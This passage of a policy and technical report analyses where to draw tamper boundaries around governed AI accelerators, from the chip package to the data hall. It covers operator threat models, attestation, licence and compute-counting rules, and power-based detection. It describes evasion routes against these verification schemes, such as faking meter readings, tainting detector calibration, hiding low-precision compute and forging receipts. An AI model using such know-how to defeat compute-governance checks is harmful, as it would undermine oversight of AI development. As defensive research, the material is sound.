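# Where to draw the tamper boundary around governed AI chips: package, board, server, rack or hall

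## What a tamper boundary is and who it must stop

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called accelerators, of which GPUs are the best-known kind. Frontier models need thousands of them, and very few firms can make the most advanced ones. This makes it attractive to regulate AI through the hardware. Under various proposals, an accelerator would give evidence of roughly where it is, count the computation that went into a model, or stop working when a licence ran out. Governed compute is AI hardware subject to rules like these, which someone other than its operator must be able to check or enforce. The operator is the company or state that holds and runs the machines, and the verifier is the outside party that wants assurance about them.

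Under all of these rules, the operator keeps the machine in its own building, where its staff can open it whenever they like. If they can alter the part that does the counting or checks the licence, the rule has little effect. That part therefore needs physical protection, and designers have to decide whether the barrier should enclose only the chip or also the circuit board, the server, the rack or the entire room.

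### From one accelerator out to the hall

Take a single Blackwell accelerator in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled system of 72 accelerators whose layout Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe. Around that one accelerator, from the inside out:

- The package is the sealed component that holds the silicon doing the arithmetic and, stacked beside it, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the model's weights.
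- The board adds power regulators, firmware storage and connectors, and in this system also a second accelerator and a general-purpose processor (CPU).
- The server, here a removable tray with two such boards, adds network cards and a small management computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which can start and update the machine independently of its main processor.
- The rack adds the switches for NVLink, a very fast connection that lets all 72 accelerators work almost as one machine.
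- The hall adds the slower network between racks, the power and cooling plant, and the people who walk in and out.

A tamper boundary is the physical surface inside which a verifier can trust the parts, because anyone who interfered with them would meet resistance, leave a trace or set off a response. It could follow the outside of a package, board, server, rack or hall. Petrie and Aarne consider the same range of sizes for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), with an enclosure the size of a data center as the extreme case. FlexHEG is a proposal to put accelerators in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small auditable chip that watches them and applies rules.

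A tamper boundary is different from a logical trust boundary, which separates the parts that a cryptographic design assumes to be honest from everything else. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features meant to keep data hidden from the machine's own operator, has a logical trust boundary. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator can encrypt its traffic with the host processor, so someone listening on the connection gets nothing useful. But the design assumes that no competent attacker will target the chip itself. NVIDIA declared "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope for that generation, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that current trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated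 regions of a processor on which confidential computing relies, also assume that the manufacturer is honest and that whoever has physical access will leave the hardware alone.

The logical boundary can differ from the physical one. Two accelerators in separate sealed packages can share one logical boundary if they encrypt the link between them. If a whole rack sits inside one tamper boundary, the links inside it may not need encryption.

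An ordinary security perimeter of fences, badge readers and guards keeps outsiders away from the machines, but it does not stop the operator, who pays for it.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper-resistant protection makes interference slow, expensive or likely to ruin the part. For example, Petrie and Aarne expect that altering logic inside the accelerator's own silicon would take advanced laboratory tools. Imperfect resistance can still be useful because, as CNAS points out, an enclosure can deter people if getting through it costs enough or risks destroying the chip.

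Tamper-evident protection lets the attacker in but leaves a mark that an inspector can find later. Inspectors of nuclear material use seals and round-the-clock cameras for this, and Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt to data centers. They concede that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but argue that defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators unnoticed is much harder than defeating one.

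Tamper-responsive protection senses an intrusion and acts on it. The standard example is the cryptographic coprocessor, a small security computer that erases its secret keys when someone breaches its casing. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers can likely compromise the best enclosures available. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the flexHEG idea, proposes a response that wipes the keys on both the accelerator and its guarantee processor and can optionally disable the accelerator permanently.

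The keys matter because a remote verifier relies on them to learn about a device. A root of trust is the protected key and circuitry from which a device proves its identity and checks its own firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 at the factory, and that the chip checks the signature on its firmware before running it. In attestation, the device signs a statement about what it is and what software it has loaded, and the verifier checks the signature. Google already uses attestation to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers.

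A signature only shows that someone used the key, though, not where the key is. An operator who copied the key out of one accelerator could sign false reports on any computer, and the reports would look genuine. So attestation, although cryptographic, needs a physical boundary around at least the small component that holds the key.

### When the operator is the attacker

In a normal data center, the operator guards against thieves, hackers, other tenants and the occasional rogue employee. It hires the guards, watches the camera feeds and holds the keys. When the chips are governed, the operator may be the party with the strongest motive to break in. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) treats anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip as an adversary, which could mean a company dodging a regulation as well as a hostile state.

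Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes a much worse case, in which the operator is a government and all its domestic companies acting together. Such an operator can build replicas of the protected hardware and practise on them in secret, so the first attempt on a real machine may be well rehearsed. The paper also treats the verifier as a threat, since a rival state would want to steal the operator's model weights. This limits how the verifier can guard against a rehearsed attack, because the operator won't accept a boundary that gives foreign inspectors unrestricted access to its machines.

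An operator that has signed an agreement and wants to stay in it is a "covert adversary", meaning that it will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. This gives the verifier a large advantage, because the attacker loses after a single detection, whereas defenders in cybersecurity usually lose if a single attack succeeds. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* also relies on this reversal. Cankaya, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, says that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret training run, then any detection chance above 10% is enough, at least on paper.

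Cankaya notes that a failed check could come from cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a bug in the verifier's software, and an operator that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection. Similarly, a cracked seal could be the result of tampering or a technician's accident. The operator and verifier therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies.

Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build hardware that can reliably show tampering without a guard nearby, and so proposes monitoring the building. Monitoring would continuously cover the outer perimeter, the verifier's cables, who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals. Neither side would trust a chip that the other side made, even after inspecting it. The arrangement closely resembles a security perimeter, except that some of the sensors belong to the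 verifier and the guards may come from diverse backgrounds. These differences change whom it can stop and make it close to a tamper boundary around a hall.

### How hostile and how capable

*Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes three settings for these mechanisms: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The settings differ in how far the operator will go and how much it minds getting caught.

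In a minimally adversarial setting, the operator has little to gain from cheating, and the signed firmware and attestation on today's chips may provide most of the security needed. Domestic regulation is the most likely example of such a setting. Petrie and Aarne think software backed by a TEE may be secure enough there, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They still class domestic companies as covert adversaries, citing Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

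A covertly adversarial setting calls for a tamper-evident boundary and inspections. It also calls for a good inventory because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an operator could tamper with a few devices and report them as "lost" when the inspectors arrive.

In an openly adversarial setting, the operator no longer cares what the verifier sees. The chips might be held by a smuggler or by a state that has just left a treaty. The boundary has to stop tampering by itself, because there will be no inspection, or none that matters.

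Ansari sorts attackers by means instead of by attitude:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors | Mostly on firmware and licence logic, rarely physical | Make cheating cost more than compliance, largely with signed firmware and roots of trust that already exist |
| Well-resourced non-state groups | Physical, but on selected devices | Make cheating cost more than compliance, with physical hardening as well |
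| Nation-states | Laboratory attacks on individual chips, or a flaw planted during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that someone can find later |

How capable an attacker is and how much it wants to stay hidden are separate scales. A smuggler may have modest tools and break the rules openly, while a state inside a treaty has the best laboratories in the world and strongly wants to hide what it is doing.

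Ansari concludes that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides for nuclear material, and that absolute tamper-proofing is unnecessary. Part of the argument is that even a state lacks the resources to work through thousands of chips one at a time. This is plausible but far from settled. Petrie and Aarne say it is difficult to estimate what each additional device would cost an attacker, and they imagine a state in open breach assigning thousands of experts to develop a systematic process. The argument also depends on the size of the boundary. Sealing 10,000 accelerators in racks of 72, rather than individually, cuts the number of boundaries an attacker must breach from 10,000 to 139.

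A tamper boundary of any size cannot stop a flaw planted before delivery, because the flaw is already inside when the enclosure is closed. Ansari considers such flaws the more serious threat from states.

### When evidence is enough

Verification mostly checks claims about the past, such as an operator's claim that it trained no model above some limit. If the operator tampered with its machines to fake the records, and the next inspection reveals the tampering, the verifier can reject the claim and the other parties can retaliate. Petrie and Aarne therefore hold that tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as tampering with a large number of devices could not go unnoticed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also concentrates on detection, assuming that retaliation can deter any attack the other side can detect.

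The words "large number" matter because random inspections are more likely to catch widespread tampering than a few altered chips. Suppose an operator has 10,000 individually sealed accelerators and inspectors examine 300 at random. If the operator has altered 100 of them, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one. If it has altered only 10, the chance drops to about 26%. Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breached enclosure, which is optimistic. These odds are acceptable for a rule about large training runs, because ten accelerators are too few for such a run.

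Detecting tampering after the fact is not enough to protect secrets such as model weights, because finding a broken seal does not recover weights that someone has already copied. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing weights might take only one compromised device, whereas getting around a licensing rule might take thousands or millions.

Rules about future use also need more than a mark that shows tampering. If an accelerator must stop when its licence expires, an operator that has decided to break the rule openly will disable the licence check and keep using it. The verifier will already know about the violation without the mark on the enclosure. For such rules, Petrie and Aarne want a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the rule or extract the keys. Erasing the keys is a weaker response. A verifier would notice that the accelerator could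 no longer authenticate itself, but the accelerator could still compute unless its design made computation depend on something erased with the keys. With permanent disablement, however, a false alarm destroys a working accelerator.

### Four questions for every level

The right size for the boundary therefore depends on the rule and the attacker. We can compare the package, board, server, rack and hall by asking the same four questions about each.

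- What does the boundary cover? A rule is only as safe as the parts it relies on, and a licence check inside a sealed package gets no help from the seal if the rule also relies on a clock out on the board.
- What crosses it? Power, coolant and data have to get in and out at every level, and the operator controls whatever is on the other side.
- How would anyone sense a breach? The answer might be a sensor in the casing, a seal that an inspector checks twice a year or a guard at the door, and these differ in how quickly they work and in whom the verifier has to trust.
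- How much does one breach yield? It could be a single accelerator, 72 of them or a whole hall, and it could also be a key that lets the operator forge reports from machines it never opened.

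## Which components each kind of rule depends on

A licence check and a count of training operations can run on the same accelerator but require protecting very different parts of the machine. A rule's dependency set is the group of parts that must all work as intended for the rule to hold. An operator who controls any one of them can get around the rule. A tamper boundary is therefore large enough for a rule only if it contains the whole set, or if cryptography protects the parts outside it.

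A part that only carries data can often stay outside the tamper boundary, because cryptography can protect the messages it carries. Suppose a licence reaches the accelerator through the host processor, which the operator controls. The host cannot forge a licence without the signing key, and if it discards a real one, the accelerator stops, which hurts only the operator. The parts that measure, decide or act usually have to be inside the boundary, because cryptography cannot ensure that a measurement is true or that a decision is carried out. If the operator feeds a false number into a sensor, the device will sign it and the signature will be valid. If the operator has bypassed the circuit that should stop the accelerator, the accelerator can correctly work out that its licence has expired and still keep running.

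To find which components a rule depends on, we need to know where the rule is evaluated, where its key is stored, where its measurements come from, which clock it uses and what it can switch off.

### Licences and location checks

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) divides a licensing system into a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could track, for example, hours, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. This choice affects which components the rule depends on, because the die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) can count its own operations, whereas an energy measurement may come from a sensor on the board.

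The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) depends on the fewest components, all of them on the die. A small circuit, repeated thousands of times across the chip, generates a random number. An outside authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key hardwired into the silicon. A valid licence adds to the circuit's allowance, and every operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing a simple job the chip needs to work, such as routing data. The private key stays with the authorizer, so the chip holds no secret worth extracting. The circuit counts operations rather than days, so it needs no clock. Petrie treats everything outside the circuit as untrusted, including the microcontroller that delivers the licences.

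Licences that expire after a set time also need a way to measure time. Petrie and Aarne would time them with a secure real-time clock or a counter of processor cycles. A real-time clock is another part to protect and has to keep running while the machine is off. A cycle counter avoids this, but an operator could secretly leave the chip idle to save up usage, so they suggest requiring usage reports as well. Petrie's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, which makes saving up usage harder but requires a new licence after every restart.

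A location check also depends on few components, because the verifier takes the measurement. The verifier's server, at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange on its own clock. A fast reply means the chip must be nearby. The operator's equipment can slow the reply down, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator can assume the worst when a reply is slow. The key is the component that needs protecting, since a device with a copy of it could answer from somewhere else.

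The key could also be stored in a separate secure processor next to the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that this would be quicker than designing new accelerators, taking perhaps one to two years to develop and another year for production and retrofitting. The reply would then show only where the secure processor is, so their design puts both chips in one enclosure. A location check does not switch anything off by itself, but a regulator could make licences depend on it.

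### Records, counts and cluster limits

To prove what it ran, an operator has to rely on more of the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the operator declares whether a workload is training or inference and which memory locations hold the weights and data. The hardware then backs the declaration with a signed certificate. The scheme assumes that both the host processors and the accelerators have secure boot, a startup check that rejects firmware without a valid signature. Without it, a tampered host could send instructions to an untampered accelerator and leave them out of the log. A chip that lacks the logging feature could also join the cluster and exchange unrecorded data with the other chips.

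Petrie and Aarne describe commercial software that already works roughly like this. It starts with attestation by the host processor and the accelerator, and a session key then signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor could also compare snapshots of memory taken at random times and ask the developer to explain how one led to the next. The clock mostly helps show that the record has no gaps. But the record cannot block any workload, because an operator can always run other software and go without the certificate.

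To make such records harder to fake, Petrie and Aarne propose an "Interlock", a component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. It would log instructions even if the host were dishonest. If nobody trusted the accelerator to follow its instructions, the guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the results. They suggest making this processor powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip. Storing the log would still be a problem, because they estimate that each accelerator would add about 10 kilobytes per second, so 100,000 of them would produce a gigabyte per second. Many devices would have to share the checking, and the verifier would have to trust all of them.

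Much of the equipment for counting operations already exists. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. Adding up the counts for a model trained on thousands of chips is harder. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each Interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches this log to whatever it sends. The receiver compares the incoming log with its own and keeps the higher number for each accelerator.

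The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if each chip kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Even for a million accelerators, the full log would take only about 30 megabytes.

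An operator could still bring in the results of an unreported run disguised as ordinary training data. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes having an auditor vouch for outside data, or holding it back for a few months. If the limit were 10^26 operations per run and each restart required a three-month wait, completing a run ten times as large in stages would take more than two years. An auditor or a public blockchain can provide the clock for this rule, outside the operator's machine. The Interlock can enforce the limit by halting the accelerator's output, but it has to be the only way into the accelerator. That is a good reason to put all of the accelerator's memory inside the enclosure, as the paper proposes.

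A limit on cluster size depends on which devices are connected to each other. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a host processor has information about its own connections but may have none about the wider network, and network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly attached to them. So none of these parts can count the whole cluster alone. Instead, every accelerator could encrypt what it sends, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys controls how many can join. This requires keys held in the accelerator or its Interlock and a measurement that verifies the other device's identity. For timing, the device only has to check periodically for a new limit. The limit can be enforced by cutting links while leaving the chip working. Petrie and colleagues suggested it as a minimal rule that owners could always fall back on if they rejected later, stricter ones.

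### The rules against the components

The table below assumes one design for each rule: a licence checked on the die, a location key on the die, a signed record that relies on secure boot in both processors, operation counts that each package keeps and passes on, and a cluster limit enforced by encrypting everything that leaves the package. A part is essential if an operator who controlled it could defeat the rule. It is helpful if protecting it from tampering makes cheating harder or gives the verifier a cross-check, and irrelevant if the operator would gain nothing by controlling it.

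| Component | Licence | Location | Signed record | Operation count | Cluster limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| HBM | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Firmware storage | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Power regulators | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Host processor | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Essential | Irrelevant | Helpful |
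| BMC | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Network card | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Switch | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

HBM is essential to three of the rules because those rules depend on controlling what data goes in and out. An operator who could read or write the memory unnoticed would have a data link that no rule covered. Firmware storage would also be essential if the die did not check signatures on the firmware it loads. The power regulators appear in every column because a disturbed supply can make a check on the die go wrong.

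Other designs would change the table. If the Interlock were in the network card, the card would become essential to the operation count. So would the NVLink switches, because the accelerators in an NVL72 exchange data over NVLink without going through the card. Some switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them. Petrie and Aarne note that such a switch would have to decrypt the data first, which makes it essential to any rule that depends on encrypted links. The host processor is "helpful" rather than essential for the cluster limit only if the accelerator encrypts or slows its connection to the host. Otherwise the host could act as a bridge to another cluster.

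### A measurement is as trustworthy as the place where it is taken

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data about what an accelerator is doing. They argue that how far to trust each source depends on whether it is measured inside the secure enclosure and how much it relies on parts that are vulnerable or hard to audit. The right-hand column applies this test to their list.

| Data source | What it could show | What has to be honest |
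|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's architecture and the state of the work | Every component between the memory and the device that reads it |
| Instructions | The kind of work | The accelerator, which must carry out the instructions it receives |
| Network traffic | How accelerators combine their work | The monitor, which must be on every path |
| Performance counters | Operations, memory use and link use | The die and its firmware |
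| Power | The type of workload, and whether other readings are plausible | The sensor and the supply wiring it covers |

Governance logic could run on a management module, the plug-in card that does the BMC's job in newer servers. The module already receives information about the board's power use, and replacing it would disturb the accelerator very little. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find its readings easier to fake because it is off the main data path. If someone feeds the module a false power reading, the training run continues unchanged. Sealing the module would protect its key and software but would not stop false readings from coming in from outside. A network card is better placed because data bound for other servers must pass through it.

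Petrie and Aarne consider power draw hard to falsify without physical changes, and the verifier can measure it with its own equipment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (running a language model and idling). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within about three seconds.

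This is impressive for a sensor outside the chip, but it depends on more than a trustworthy sensor. Someone has to record the permitted work on the operator's own machine, and the operator can try to run training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Detection therefore also depends on the recording session, which the verifier has to supervise. The probe also did not measure the current that the card draws through its slot on the board. Kimpson tested only one small model on one accelerator, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

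Power is a much worse measure of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assume a perfect meter that nobody can tamper with. Even then, the energy used per operation varies, and the operator controls most of the factors that affect it. On an NVIDIA A100, they measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format.

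Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used a 16-bit format. The cost still ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because of the numbers being multiplied. An operator can run the declared work on cheap numbers, let the verifier assume they were expensive, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at about 0.51 picojoules each. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the machine's capacity, two limits apply to the hidden work, measured as a multiple of that same capacity:

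- It cannot exceed about 2.14h + 0.26, or the total energy would look suspicious. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the machine draws when idle.
- It cannot exceed 2(1 − h), because it has to fit into the remaining time, in which the machine can do 8-bit work at twice the speed.

The limits meet at h = 0.42, where the hidden work could be as much as 1.16 times the machine's capacity for 16-bit operations. This worst case may not be achievable, but a working example hid 0.41 times that capacity.

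The figure can fall to 0.059, but only if the verifier reruns the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can rule out both the least demanding kinds of hidden work and a cold, idle card. Nobody can yet deploy a reliable way to learn the clock speed. The accelerator could report it, but the verifier would then have to trust the die, which the external meter was supposed to avoid. The study covers single accelerators, and the equivalent limit for a whole facility is still unknown.

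A meter can be much further from the chips if it only has to detect that some large training run is going on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in simulated power data for an entire facility. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. On this evidence, power readings are useful for cross-checking what kind of work is running, but they are a poor substitute for counters.

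### Is a smaller dependency set always better?

O'Gara and colleagues suggest running the monitoring and enforcement on a few trusted components so that there is less to defend. This makes sense when two designs enforce the same rule equally well. A licence that relies only on the die is easier to protect than one that also needs an uncompromised host processor, clock and firmware chip.

A rule that fails if any one of its components is compromised gets weaker with each component added. Components that only check the rule make it stronger when a verifier compares their independent measurements, because an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. Cankaya's proposed system takes this second approach. Network taps capture evidence of what ran, and several different trusted computers then repeat the work, so no single computer has to be fully trustworthy.

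Many of the rules people care about concern a whole training run, which nobody can judge from one chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, looked at alone, may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. At the roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second that they give for an H100, one accelerator would need about 1,600 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 total operations, so checking chips individually would never reveal a run of that size.

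A rule about the whole run does not require a boundary around the entire cluster. It can rely on a set of small boundaries, joined by cryptography, because of the counts that travel with each result. Petrie and colleagues call these counts "receipts".

The dependency set is still large, however, because it now includes the protected parts of every accelerator that took part. Defeating the licence check on one accelerator frees only that accelerator, but defeating its guarantee processor could be far more useful to an attacker, because the device could then pass on results from an unreported cluster with a false receipt. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about cluster limits, where a few compromised devices could carry training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

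Some of the computation may also come from chips with no protected parts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer training methods can combine different types of hardware, so an operator could add older, unregistered chips to a run on registered ones and pass a threshold without the regulator noticing. No tamper boundary on the registered chips can prevent this, although an audited rule for outside data would make it harder to do. A registry covering most existing chips would also help, since distributed training is less efficient and needs more hardware in total. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to cause the most trouble for workload records and cluster limits, and less for licences and location checks.

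A licence check on the die does not show what the accelerator is being used for. Petrie and Aarne suggest that renewing the licence could depend on evidence that past use followed the rules. In that case, the off-switch still needs only the die, but the decision to renew relies on every component that produced the evidence.

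## The accelerator package

The package is the smallest of the five boundaries and the only one that every accelerator already has. The chipmaker closes it before the operator receives the chip. For any larger boundary, someone would have to design and fit a secure enclosure and find a way to cool its contents. If the package protected every part that a rule relies on, nobody would need a larger enclosure.

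### Dies, memory and the wiring between them

Lithography machines can print a die only up to a certain size, so the makers of large accelerators join several dies, often called chiplets, in one package. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator has two compute dies of around 800 square millimetres each, about as large as anyone can manufacture, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). The dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging because the compute dies and memory stacks share a base instead of sitting on top of one another. A thicker substrate underneath spreads the connections out to the board, and a lid or cold plate on top draws off the heat.

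Accelerator package designs vary. According to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a package from NVIDIA's previous generation contains two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, connected by small silicon bridges.

Most of the data never leaves the package. NVIDIA (2026), in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*, gives these peak speeds:

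| Link | What it connects to the compute dies | Gigabytes per second | Leaves the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Memory | 22,000 | No |
| NVLink | Other accelerators | 3,600 | Yes |
| NVLink-C2C | The host processor, with shared memory | 1,800 | Yes |
| PCIe | The host, over a standard connection | 256 | Yes |

The memory connection and the link between the two compute dies both stay inside the package. At peak, the three links that leave the package carry about a quarter as much data as the memory connection. A boundary around the package therefore encloses the traffic whose encryption would add the most overhead. Power, a reference clock and firmware still have to come in from the board.

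### The case for stopping here

The argument for relying on the package is that the manufacturer seals it in the factory, so the operator never handles the parts separately. Reaching the circuits takes rare tools, and they are so small that very few organisations could alter one and leave the chip working. The protection also stays with the chip when it is stored, resold or smuggled, unlike the protection of a guarded hall. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location, so whatever stops that chip has to be built in already.

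Breaching a package also compromises only one accelerator. NVIDIA burns a different identity key into each chip, so an attacker who extracts one key can impersonate only that device.

The claim about rare tools is plausible, but the published support for it is thin. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, argues that modern packages have so many layers, such dense wiring and such protective coatings that anyone trying to reach the internal connections or the HBM would have a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. However, the paper gives this as a reason for leaving such attacks out of its threat model and does not test it. Vendors' security claims generally assume that the package holds, so they are weak evidence that it would hold against a state with its own laboratories.

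How much the risk of damage deters someone also depends on what they want. An operator who hopes to run an accelerator without a licence gains nothing from breaking it, but one who wants a key or a copy of model weights may need the chip only once. An operator with 10,000 accelerators would also lose little by ruining a few while practising.

A tamper barrier on the package travels with the chip, but current attestation doesn't provide good evidence that the barrier is still intact. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that vendors give customers ways to be confident that nobody meaningfully modified the hardware in shipping without detection. The checks they describe, on the chip's fused key and signed firmware, should catch a counterfeit chip or replaced firmware, but they are less useful against physical changes. Gu and colleagues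 found that an NVIDIA attestation report has 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as firmware or configuration. Changing a wire between the die and its memory would not change the firmware's hash.

### Plaintext in the memory stacks

With confidential computing on, an NVIDIA accelerator controls which code may read its HBM, but the data there is unencrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) attributes this to performance, because the chip has to read the model's weights on every pass and encrypting them would slow every access. The paper concludes that someone with physical access to the memory could recover the weights even with confidential computing on.

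NVIDIA makes a different choice for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the package. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's confidential-computing software, the accelerator encrypts its traffic with these chips. This suggests that NVIDIA thinks data needs encryption only once it leaves the package. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection of "GPU execution, memory, and register states" across a rack, but doesn't specify whether that includes encrypting the contents of HBM.

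Signed records, operation counts and cluster limits all rely on the HBM, so leaving it unencrypted puts them at risk as well as exposing the weights to theft. For these rules, the tamper boundary has to enclose the whole package, not just the compute dies.

CloakLM tries to make captured memory less useful by shuffling a model's layers and scattering its pages around the HBM, so that a raw copy doesn't contain the weights in a recognisable order. Jain and colleagues report near-normal speeds with LLaMA and Qwen models, and they describe their goal as making attacks harder, not achieving secrecy. CloakLM could help a company that rents accelerators from a cloud it doesn't trust. But it depends on the operating system, drivers and serving software being trustworthy, and in governed compute the operator usually runs all three and so would already know where the layers and pages are.

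### Graphcore kept plaintext on the die

One earlier accelerator, the GC200 from the British chip company Graphcore, did without a boundary around external memory by spreading roughly 900 megabytes of memory among 1,472 small cores on the die instead of using HBM. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes security extensions that Microsoft and Graphcore built into the processor. The design went to the factory in 2020. Code and data are unencrypted only inside the chip, and encryption engines protect traffic between the chip and the host.

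The extensions took up less than 1% of the chip's area and slowed standard training workloads by less than 5%, while the encryption engines kept up with a host connection of 32 gigabytes per second. Each protected workload had the whole chip to itself, so no other user's program could run alongside it and gather information about it through shared resources.

Today's accelerators are unlikely to achieve the same result. A Rubin package holds 320 times as much memory as a GC200, and its memory connection is nearly 700 times as fast as the link that Graphcore had to encrypt. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 78 GC200s. Keeping its weights on the dies would replace much of the memory traffic with traffic between chips, which would itself need encryption.

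The prototype lacked that encryption. Its root of trust was also a separate chip on the board, so its connection to the processor was exposed too. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that physical attacks could exploit both weaknesses, and expected later generations to fix them by moving the root of trust onto the die and encrypting the links. They still trusted the package to keep attackers out of the silicon.

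### What the package leaves outside

A sealed accelerator depends on the board to start up. Gu and colleagues note that a memory chip attached to the accelerator can store the setting that turns on confidential computing at the next reset. On the H100, the host's driver supplies some of the firmware, and a security processor on the die checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. Some systems add an external microcontroller that checks the security processor's firmware. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces this external check to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and says it is meant to determine whether the firmware is still valid or NVIDIA has revoked it.

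The die checks firmware signatures, so storing the firmware outside the package does little to help an attacker run forged firmware. Old firmware is a harder problem, because a version with a known flaw still has a genuine signature. If only a microcontroller on the board checked for revoked versions, the operator could physically reach it. The attestation report helps because it identifies the firmware version, so a verifier can reject an old one.

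Power is harder to secure with signatures. TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington* describes power circuitry surrounding each Rubin package on its board, all of it outside the seal. The operator can disturb the power supply or measure the chip's power use, which varies with the data being processed and can reveal secrets such as keys. Ansari notes that in smartcards and payment terminals, protection against such leaks takes up chip area, power and design effort. Proposals for governed accelerators mostly ignore this overhead. A stronger lid wouldn't reduce it, since the chip can't work without its power connections.

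### Checking what the factory put inside

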